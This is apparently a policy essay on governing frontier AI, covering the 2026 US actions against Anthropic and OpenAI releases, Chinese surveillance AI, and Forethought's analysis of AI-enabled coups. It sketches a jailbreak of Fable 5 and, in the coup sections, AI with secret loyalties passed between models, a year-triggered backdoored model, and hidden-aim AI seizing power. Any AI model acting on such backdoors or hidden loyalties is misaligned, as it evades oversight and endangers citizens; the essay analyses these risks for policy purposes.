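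*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades. It is more concerned with the risk that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies might press a regulator to protect their jobs from AI. That concern is reasonable for an agency with broad powers, but such pressure is much less likely if the agency can act only against catastrophic risks, because a rule about pathogens, for example, would do little to protect lawyers' jobs.

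Dickinson treats the danger of capture as a reason to avoid AI-specific laws and rely on general ones, such as the law of negligence. But industry influence can also prevent a rule from being made. Anyone who says that a safety law is captured should show which company caused which provision and how the public lost by it, and the same standard should apply to anyone who says that companies blocked a law.

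### Remedies with evidence behind them

The strongest evidence favors having a second examiner. State and federal examiners usually take turns inspecting American banks chartered by a state, on a fixed schedule. In 2014, Sumit Agarwal and colleagues used this rotation to compare how the two treated the same banks. Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did, and banks in states with especially lenient examiners failed more often. Because the schedule decided who came regardless of the bank's condition, the gap in downgrades must come mainly from the examiners. The researchers found that state officials' concern for the local economy explained part of the gap, but found little sign that hopes of a job in banking did.

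An AI law could copy this by having the Commerce Department's testers and another body, perhaps at the Department of Energy, alternate between developers. The FAA has tried something a little similar with Boeing, taking over the final approval of each new MAX in 2019 and then letting the company resume the task in alternate weeks in September 2025. The experiment with factories in Gujarat also provides good evidence for assigning auditors by lottery and paying them from a common fund. Hadfield and Clark note that having several regulators also lets the government compare their reports.

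Other remedies are plausible but less well tested. Wei and colleagues recommend technical staff for the government, independent funding for researchers and auditors, and stricter rules on taking industry jobs. However, an agency that forbids its engineers to work in the industry afterward will find it harder to recruit them. Most of the experts doubted that disclosing lobbyists' meetings would be enough, and many thought that nobody could do much about a shared outlook.

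Public comment periods cost little to keep, and the citation study suggests that universities and advocacy groups already use them well, but they open only after a proposal exists. One expert told Wei and colleagues that the most important stage may come earlier, when officials are deciding what the law should look like. Anthropic's draft reached lawmakers at that stage, and the public read it only because somebody leaked it. If congressional offices had to publish any bill text they receive from a company, other people could respond in time, though companies could still make their suggestions by telephone.

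## How the US government controlled AI releases in 2026

The US government owned no frontier developer in 2026, but it took two new models off the market, held back a third, and tried to bar one company from government business. Congress had passed no licensing law for AI, so officials used procurement law, export controls and informal requests. These interventions are the closest any democracy has come to testing state custody, though they were brief and mostly involved one company, Anthropic.

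### The dispute with the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts of what followed. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not directly see how the military used its models and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

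In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. A Pentagon spokesman said the department wanted neither use, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was therefore mainly about whether a supplier could restrict the military's lawful uses of its AI.

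Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth said, he would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would bar it from defense work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

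Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth also barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. He made the formal designation on March 3.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the sanctions were illegal. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, which officials had written after two of the three actions it defended. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic could access its models after delivery, but the government later backed away from that claim. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust a company that criticised it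 in the press.

Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, had denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied the supply chain statute. She pointed out that the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract after announcing the sanctions, and said it was still free to choose another supplier. The government planned to appeal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

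The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the second statute, a 2018 law on procurement security. On September 25 it ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk in its systems (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). At the hearing in May, the two judges who later ruled for the Pentagon worried that the model was an unpredictable "black box". The third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, saw no evidence of malice and called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). If unpredictability is enough to justify the label, the Pentagon could exclude any developer, since the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than other opaque models.

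In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling still blocks the wider ban.

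The best argument for the Pentagon comes from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a vital military supplier keeping control over lawful uses of its technology. That is a good reason to change suppliers, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with, but a poor reason to stop a defense contractor from using Claude for its civilian work.

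### From Mythos to a voluntary framework

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected technology firms and organisations responsible for critical software. The announcement helped improve Anthropic's relations with the White House. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system, and that the president's chief of staff took up his concerns and helped reopen contact with the company. By early June, according to press reports cited in The Cairo Review, the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was then arguing in court that Anthropic's products were a security risk.

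Officials drafted an executive order that would have given the government 90 days to examine powerful models before release. Trump shelved the draft in May because he feared it would hold back innovation. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says that David Sacks, who had left as AI czar in March, helped persuade him and dropped his opposition once the review period fell to 30 days.

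Trump signed the shorter version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. Under the order, the NSA's director must decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. Agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework under which developers would offer early access. The order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, written before the export controls, notes that the 30-day period comes before a developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Many press reports described it instead as a review before public release. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so in principle the public might never get it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling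 Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources the testing would have.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, more than seven weeks before the framework was due. The two share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was intended for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

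At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received the order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, to cut off all foreign nationals. The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The fullest explanation came from an unnamed official who spoke to Axios and was quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model now had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks.

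The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that the method was essentially to ask the model to read particular code and fix it, which defenders do every day. It warned that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release anything.

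Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's later tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model tested could write the same demonstration code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. If that is right, the reported capability was still available in other models despite the order.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. On June 26 the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

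In his letter, quoted by 9to5Mac, Lutnick said that Anthropic no longer needed an export license because it had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future releases. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research. Some of these promises extended work it already did with the government, but it made them while its best products were returning after a government ban, so they are hard to call purely voluntary.

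The unnamed official had said the government imposed the controls because it needed time to protect its own systems, but in the letter lifting them, Lutnick cited Anthropic's promises instead. The timing fits the official's explanation, since the June order required agencies to issue new cybersecurity directives by July 2. The government has not published the evidence behind the first letter or an account of what it secured in the meantime. The Cairo Review considers it possible that officials had classified information about Chinese access to Mythos, but unlikely that this was the main reason for the controls.

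It is also unclear who made the decision. Lutnick signed the letter, but Amazon had taken its concerns to Bessent, and Axios reported that Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, disagreed over the response. The Cairo Review concludes that companies, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised the procedure.

### The GPT-5.6 launch and the secret framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Altman called this "bad news" in a public post. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

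OpenAI delayed the release without a formal order, so it had nothing to challenge in court. It had also just seen what happened to a competitor that reportedly refused a similar request. The GPT-5.6 delay is stronger evidence of de facto licensing than the Fable 5 emergency order, which could have been an exception, because OpenAI waited for approval as if it were required.

The Center for American Progress says that the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, and that several senators wrote to ask for information about it.

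### Five tests of lawful licensing

A fair licensing system normally has a published standard, gives reasons, treats similar cases alike, allows appeals and answers to the legislature. The three interventions did poorly on most of these tests.

| Test | Pentagon's designation | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published standard | Two statutes, with disputed meaning | None for a dangerous model | None |
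| Stated reasons | A short memo, partly after the fact | No details in the letter | None published |
| Equal treatment | One supplier singled out | One company, though rivals' models had the reported ability | A second company, by request |
| Appeal | Two courts, with opposite results | Settled by negotiation | No order to appeal |
| Role of Congress | Wrote both statutes | Wrote export law, but not for recalling AI models | None |

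The missing standard is the most serious failure. The government could publish the level of danger that triggers a restriction while keeping the test questions secret. Some of the tests have to stay secret, or developers could train their models to pass them and hackers could learn what to look for. But if officials did not know the requirements, as Dean Ball complained in his June essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, even a company with access to the secret tests could not have known whether it would pass.

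The evidence on whether the government treated the companies equally is mixed. The administration had been fighting Anthropic since the winter, and the Brennan Center notes that the order raised suspicions of a connection to that dispute, which allies of the administration denied. The request to OpenAI two weeks later counts against that suspicion, because officials who only wanted to hurt Anthropic had no reason to delay its biggest competitor. The government made a polite request to OpenAI but suddenly ordered a recall from Anthropic. However, Fable 5 was already in public use, and Anthropic had reportedly refused a government request.

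In practice, companies could do little to contest the export controls in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies, so Anthropic would have had to rely mainly on constitutional arguments. A lawsuit could also have outlasted the controls, which were in place for 18 days. Lin's final ruling on the Pentagon's sanctions came six months after Trump announced them. Companies also have a good reason not to sue officials whose approval they expect to need for their next model.

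The Center for American Progress calls the export controls a "stark contradiction" of the June order, which had disclaimed licensing. The contradiction is more political than legal, because the disclaimer says only that one section of the order does not authorise a licensing system, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. Commerce used one of those powers. Developers misread the disclaimer if they took it as a promise that no official would block a release, though the administration had encouraged that reading.

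### The critics

The Center for American Progress worries most about favoritism. It argues that a secret framework would let a president give one party's national committee, but not the other's, early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family had invested in. It gives no evidence that either has happened. It also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to courts and possibly a power for Congress to overrule the president. The bills before Congress would provide some of these safeguards.

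When Trump signed the June order, Ball argued that it made approval compulsory while calling it voluntary. Later that month he told Axios that the sudden withdrawal also undermined the administration's program to sell American AI abroad. A foreign bank or ministry that builds its systems on an American model now has to consider that Washington could cut off access overnight. The Cairo Review expects this risk to make open models more attractive, particularly Chinese ones, over which American officials have much less control.

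The Brennan Center doubts that the government has enough staff for the new testing. By June the administration had cut a third of the workforce at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies in charge of the testing, and proposed a further budget cut of $700 million. The Brennan Center also notes that the June order does not specify what happens if officials and a developer still disagree after the 30 days. The developer could apparently release its model, but would have to consider what happened to Fable 5.

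Just Security warned that the leading companies could gain from the arrangement. The order has agencies write the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no one else, so a few firms could help decide who counts as a trusted partner and keep smaller competitors waiting. Anthropic's ban shows that large developers can also lose from official discretion. But after the ban, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. If the government adopts that scale, the companies will have written much of the standard that officials lacked in June. The companies have the right expertise and their scale may well be good, but outsiders would need a chance to comment before it became a condition of release.

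### The case for acting fast

The government's defenders can cite Anthropic's own account of the danger. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model, so it was mainly its safeguards that kept those abilities from the public. Anthropic also expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Officials had reason to be alarmed when a large company with its own security researchers reported a way around the safeguards three days after the launch.

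They also had few good tools. No statute let anyone pause a dangerous release, Congress was unlikely to pass one before the midterm elections, and the voluntary framework did not yet exist. The official said the administration had asked for a pause first. Export controls worked immediately, and the department lifted them within three weeks, after a fix and further tests. Transformer called the result the worst version of a licensing system but agreed that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight.

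Whether acting quickly was worth the cost depends on how much danger the order removed. For example, if the withdrawal cost Anthropic and its customers $1 billion, and a major attack on banks or hospitals would have cost $100 billion, the order would break even by cutting the chance of such an attack by one percentage point. The reduction was close to zero if attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, but it could have been much larger if Amazon's technique was a first step toward a universal jailbreak.

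This defense is stronger for the first days than for the months that followed. An official who must act in one evening can hardly hold a hearing first, but the government could have explained its decision afterward. Anthropic publicly described the technique on the day of the order, so keeping that method secret protected little. Even if other evidence had to stay classified, a judge or a congressional committee could have examined it in private.

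### What outsiders can and cannot know

Officials removed two models with only a letter and delayed a third with only a request. They ended both restrictions fairly quickly, so broad discretion need not mean a long ban. The main limits on that discretion were the officials' own judgment and the companies' bargaining power. Courts partly constrained the Pentagon, but only after months.

It is much harder to say whether the order made the public safer, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Fable 5 had stayed online from June 12 to July 1. The lack of a known disaster during the ban is weak evidence that the order helped, since there was no known disaster in the three days before it either. Without a ban, Anthropic might have fixed the flaw just as quickly, or it might have spent longer arguing that the flaw was minor.

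Some of the missing evidence probably exists. CAISI could publish its results for the old and new safeguards, leaving out anything useful to attackers. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, so it could have searched its June 9 to 12 records for other people using Amazon's technique. The government's fears would look better founded if many people had tried it on real targets, but finding nobody would be weak evidence about the following weeks, when news of the jailbreak would have led far more people to look for it.

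## How rulers could misuse AI in state custody

In 2026 American officials mostly used their power over AI to keep models away from people. A government with custody can also use AI against its own citizens. Police in China have done this for years with facial recognition, an older and narrower technology than frontier models, and economists have measured some of the results. A greater fear is that AI could let a ruler do without the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. That has never happened, so the reasons to expect it are theoretical.

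### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI helps the Chinese government control unrest, and whether the government's purchases help AI companies. They counted 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from news reports. They also searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition software, and picked out those made by police and other security agencies.

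Police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so police seem to have been reacting to it rather than preparing for it.

A growing city might have both more protests and more money for new technology, so the researchers used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. On days when unrest occurred elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain helped predict whether it also broke out locally. A thunderstorm should not otherwise affect what the police buy. Purchases also rose after unrest predicted from the weather, by nearly twice as much.

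The effect on later protests was harder to measure, because police had bought more of the software in places where unrest was common. The researchers therefore looked at how much unrest occurred when the weather favored it. Where police had one standard deviation more facial recognition, such weather added about a quarter fewer incidents (for example, six instead of eight). The margin of error is wide, from almost no reduction to about half. The reduction was larger where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies also made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect efficient local government.

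A year after buying the software, police forces were also hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs.

The companies gained too. In the two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company released about ten extra software products, an increase of roughly 49 percent. Some were for commercial customers, and the company became about three times as likely to start exporting. Access to government data probably helped. One contract in Heilongjiang Province, for example, required a system covering at least 30 million people. A company that grows this way has little reason to object to how the police use its products.

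Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main reason for its success in AI. They had to infer the police's motives from the timing of the contracts, and their data end before chatbots became common. *Chinese Surveillance and AI*, a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, cites a report that identifies four areas in which the Communist Party rapidly expanded its use of advanced AI between 2023 and 2025.

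### Exports of surveillance AI

Beraja, Kao and colleagues then used company announcements and news reports to identify 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021 (*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, 2025). China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. An autocracy or weak democracy was about 22 percentage points more likely than a mature democracy to buy surveillance AI from China, after allowing for wealth, distance and trade in other advanced technologies. American exports showed no such pattern.

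Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, although their imports of other advanced technology did not rise. Their elections and other political institutions tended to get worse at the same time. This doesn't prove that the surveillance AI caused the decline, because a ruler who is cracking down may buy it and harass the opposition in the same year. American companies may also not disclose sales to dictators, but leaving out American exports gave similar results.

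More recent evidence comes from leaked documents from Geedge Networks, which sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, China's internet filtering system. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security, interprets the documents as evidence that China may be starting to use AI to combine data on large populations and predict dissent. The paper uses the leak to argue for stricter American export controls.

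### Surveillance in democracies

Democracies buy this technology too. In the trade data, mature democracies averaged about 18 import deals each and other countries between eight and nine, probably because democracies tend to be richer. Beraja and colleagues found no decline in election quality in mature democracies that imported Chinese surveillance AI. Police could still misuse the technology against a minority or a protest movement without affecting elections.

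The other evidence on democracies is mostly individual cases. In 2020 a British appeals court ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. British police kept using it under revised rules. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law to ban Pride marches and let police identify attendees with facial recognition. Organisers estimated that more than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June despite the ban.

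In March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department planned to use AI to search foreign students' social media and revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. In September a federal judge found that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting foreign students and academics for pro-Palestinian speech, though the case concerned the whole policy rather than the software. Courts in Britain and the United States stepped in only after officials had acted, but protesters in China can't expect even that.

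### How China steers its AI companies

Chinese police buy from the facial-recognition industry but mostly do not own it. Similarly, the government steers frontier-model companies without owning them, as The Cairo Review described. In 2026, the government tightened its control over where these companies' technology, money and staff may go.

The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, gives several examples. In April China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a startup with Chinese founders. By early July the Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreigners' access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Officials also discussed restricting who may fund AI startups and treating leaks of AI technology as national security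 crimes.

The controls also apply to people. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), an article for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, relays a Bloomberg report that some leading AI specialists at private companies need permission to travel abroad. For some executives, the rule now covers spouses and children, even on short trips. It is not a general travel ban, and nobody outside the government seems to know how many families it affects.

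In October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover companies that run a model containing restricted technology overseas, but not foreigners who use one through a website or app. Companies had to begin registering some transfers at once, before the rules were final. But the government does not want to ruin the industry. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes an account linked to state television saying companies "can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual."

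Where the Chinese state does hold shares, the stake can be tiny. In 2021 a state-backed company took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats.

Whether a company can refuse a government order and stay in business matters more for preventing misuse than who owns it. Beijing does not need to own a company to decide where it sells its models or whether its founder may travel abroad. Anthropic refused the Pentagon and could then sue, but a Chinese developer that refused Beijing would be taking a much greater risk. Nationalization would therefore change less in China than in the United States, where it would remove a company that can still refuse government orders.

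### Why rulers need other people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to turn up. On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. A commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out, and within three hours of the declaration enough of them had gathered to vote against the decree. If the troops had been robots that obeyed only the president, they might have emptied the building before the vote.

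The forecast is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as hacking, political strategy and weapons design, and about robots that can replace soldiers. No army has replaced its soldiers with robots, but a ruler could replace many officials with software alone. The drop in Chinese police hiring may be a small early sign of this.

The most direct danger is AI that puts a leader's orders above the law. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In a crisis, an army might rush out robots that obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when they conflict. State custody makes this danger worse. Presidents often command the armed forces and can present a demand for obedience as ordinary discipline. If the government also runs the AI developer, the engineers who would have to build in that obedience work for it. A company head could demand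 the same loyalty from AI that replaces the company's staff, but does not command an army that could use such AI.

AI could also have secret loyalties, which Forethought thinks would most likely come from company heads. A chief executive who had replaced most engineers with obedient AI could order it to make the next model secretly loyal to the executive, and each model could pass the loyalty on until some were controlling weapons. Simple versions of such hidden behavior already exist. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior.

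State custody might reduce the risk of secret loyalties if it let outside inspectors examine every developer's training data and code. A full takeover could increase that risk, because the head of the national project could plant a secret loyalty and no rival developer would be left to look for it.

Exclusive access would give a few people much stronger AI than anyone else has, which they could use to plan, hack or design weapons while their opponents relied on older models. This could happen in a private company, since executives can use new models before the public does, but a centralized project would make it much more likely by removing competitors. Even light forms of custody can contribute to this gap. The NSA reportedly had Mythos while the public, for good security reasons, did not. A similar gap with a much stronger model could give officials a large advantage over the opposition.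 But the state could also narrow the gap by requiring developers to share their best models with legislators and courts.

### From powerful AI to a coup

Forethought describes four ways to seize power with military AI.

| Path | How it would work | Would the army already need autonomous weapons? | Who could attempt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | Weapons obey one leader even when an order is illegal | Yes | A head of state or senior officer |
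| Secret loyalty | Weapons pass every test, then obey a hidden master | Yes | Most likely the head of an AI developer |
| Hacking | An attacker disables some weapons and takes over others | Yes | Anyone with far better hacking AI than the defenders |
| Secret build-up | AI designs and makes weapons without human staff who might talk | No | A head of state, or a company with many factories and robots |

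An elected leader might not need weapons to stay in power. Governments have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. With enough AI, a president could search every opponent's tax returns for mistakes while ignoring allies' returns, and could replace officials who objected. Each step might be legal, or at least arguably legal. If the president then ignored an election result, there might be few people left in a position to object.

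AI income could also weaken voters' power over their government. Political scientists have found that governments that live on oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens, because they depend less on taxes. Forethought expects that taxes on AI companies could have a similar effect, and state ownership would give a government AI income even more directly. Norway has avoided this problem, though it was a stable democracy before it found oil.

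### Safeguards a government might remove

Forethought wants safeguards in place before AI can help with a coup. Most of the safeguards it proposes would work well against a lone plotter but less well against a government that set out to remove them.

Developers could train AI to refuse unlawful orders. For autonomous weapons, Forethought also suggests that no single person should command enough of them to stage a coup and, more tentatively, that the weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens. A government that held the weights could retrain the model to obey. A government that rented the model would have to persuade the company or find another supplier, as the Pentagon did. Either government could also change the law, or have its lawyers produce a plausible argument that an order was legal. The AI would then have to settle a constitutional dispute by itself, and few people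 would want an army that did that. Making the AI defer to a court would reduce the problem but could give the judges enough power to stage a coup themselves. Refusal would be most useful in plain cases, such as an order to arrest the whole legislature.

Auditors need deep access to a model to find hidden loyalties. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data succeeded, while the team that could only send it questions failed. Forethought also proposes storing a digital fingerprint of each model in several places, so that others could tell if someone had altered it. But audits protect citizens from their government less well than they protect a government from a disloyal developer, because a government could dismiss the auditors, refuse them security clearances or classify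 their findings. It might not even need secrecy, because it could openly demand a loyal model.

Buying from several suppliers would limit the damage any one could do. If three companies each supplied a third of an army's robots, a secret loyalty in one company's models would affect only that third. That might still be enough for a coup, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. The arrangement would also fail if all three companies used the same developer's AI to design their robots, or if every robot obeyed the same president. A government that wanted more obedient robots could give all the contracts to the most willing company, but that would take time, and the other companies would have good reason to protest in public.

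Legislatures and courts could have access to the same AI as the president. An opposition party could then use it to check the government's claims or look for signs of a plot. The government could respond by withdrawing clearances, supplying a weaker version or restricting computing power so that, for example, the president could run a million copies of a model and the legislature only a hundred. The legislature would be safer with its own budget and a contract with a private developer, but no such contract would be possible if a government project had replaced all the private developers.

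Putting these safeguards into law would help only if officials obeyed the law. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards, but offers three reasons to adopt them anyway. Some of them, such as the terms of a contract, need another party's consent to change. Many leaders might seize power only if an easy chance came up, and safeguards would make such chances rarer. And since nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, everyone has an interest in making it hard. I would add

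 that an attempt to remove a safeguard can serve as a warning, as long as other people can see it and still have the power to respond.

### How likely is an AI-enabled coup?

The checks on rulers in established democracies depend partly on people who can refuse orders. South Korea's checks worked in 2024 partly because soldiers held back long enough for lawmakers to vote. Coups have been rare in established democracies, although Forethought cites a count of more than 200 successful coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010. The export study found no damage to elections in mature democracies, but those countries were buying tools for human police, who could still refuse to make an arrest. A constitution would give less protection if the people who now enforce it no longer controlled any force. Democracies therefore have good reason to decide who commands autonomous weapons before they buy many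 of them.

Company heads could attempt a coup too, so keeping the state out of AI would not remove the danger. They would be better placed than most officials to plant a secret loyalty in an AI system. But they would still have to overcome or infiltrate the armed forces, which a president already commands. Full state custody would put the AI developer and the armed forces under the same person. Forethought prefers partnerships with companies to nationalization, and suggests contracts that let both the government and the developer veto especially dangerous projects. The developer's veto would be weak if the government could ruin the company for using it.

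Someone planning a coup might also lose control of the AI. That risk could deter a cautious plotter, and Forethought agrees that people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously unreliable. But AI that hid its own aims would look reliable, so the coup might go ahead and succeed, and the AI might later take power from the new ruler. Better methods of controlling AI would make such a takeover less likely, but they would also remove the deterrent, because a ruler could then count on the AI to obey.
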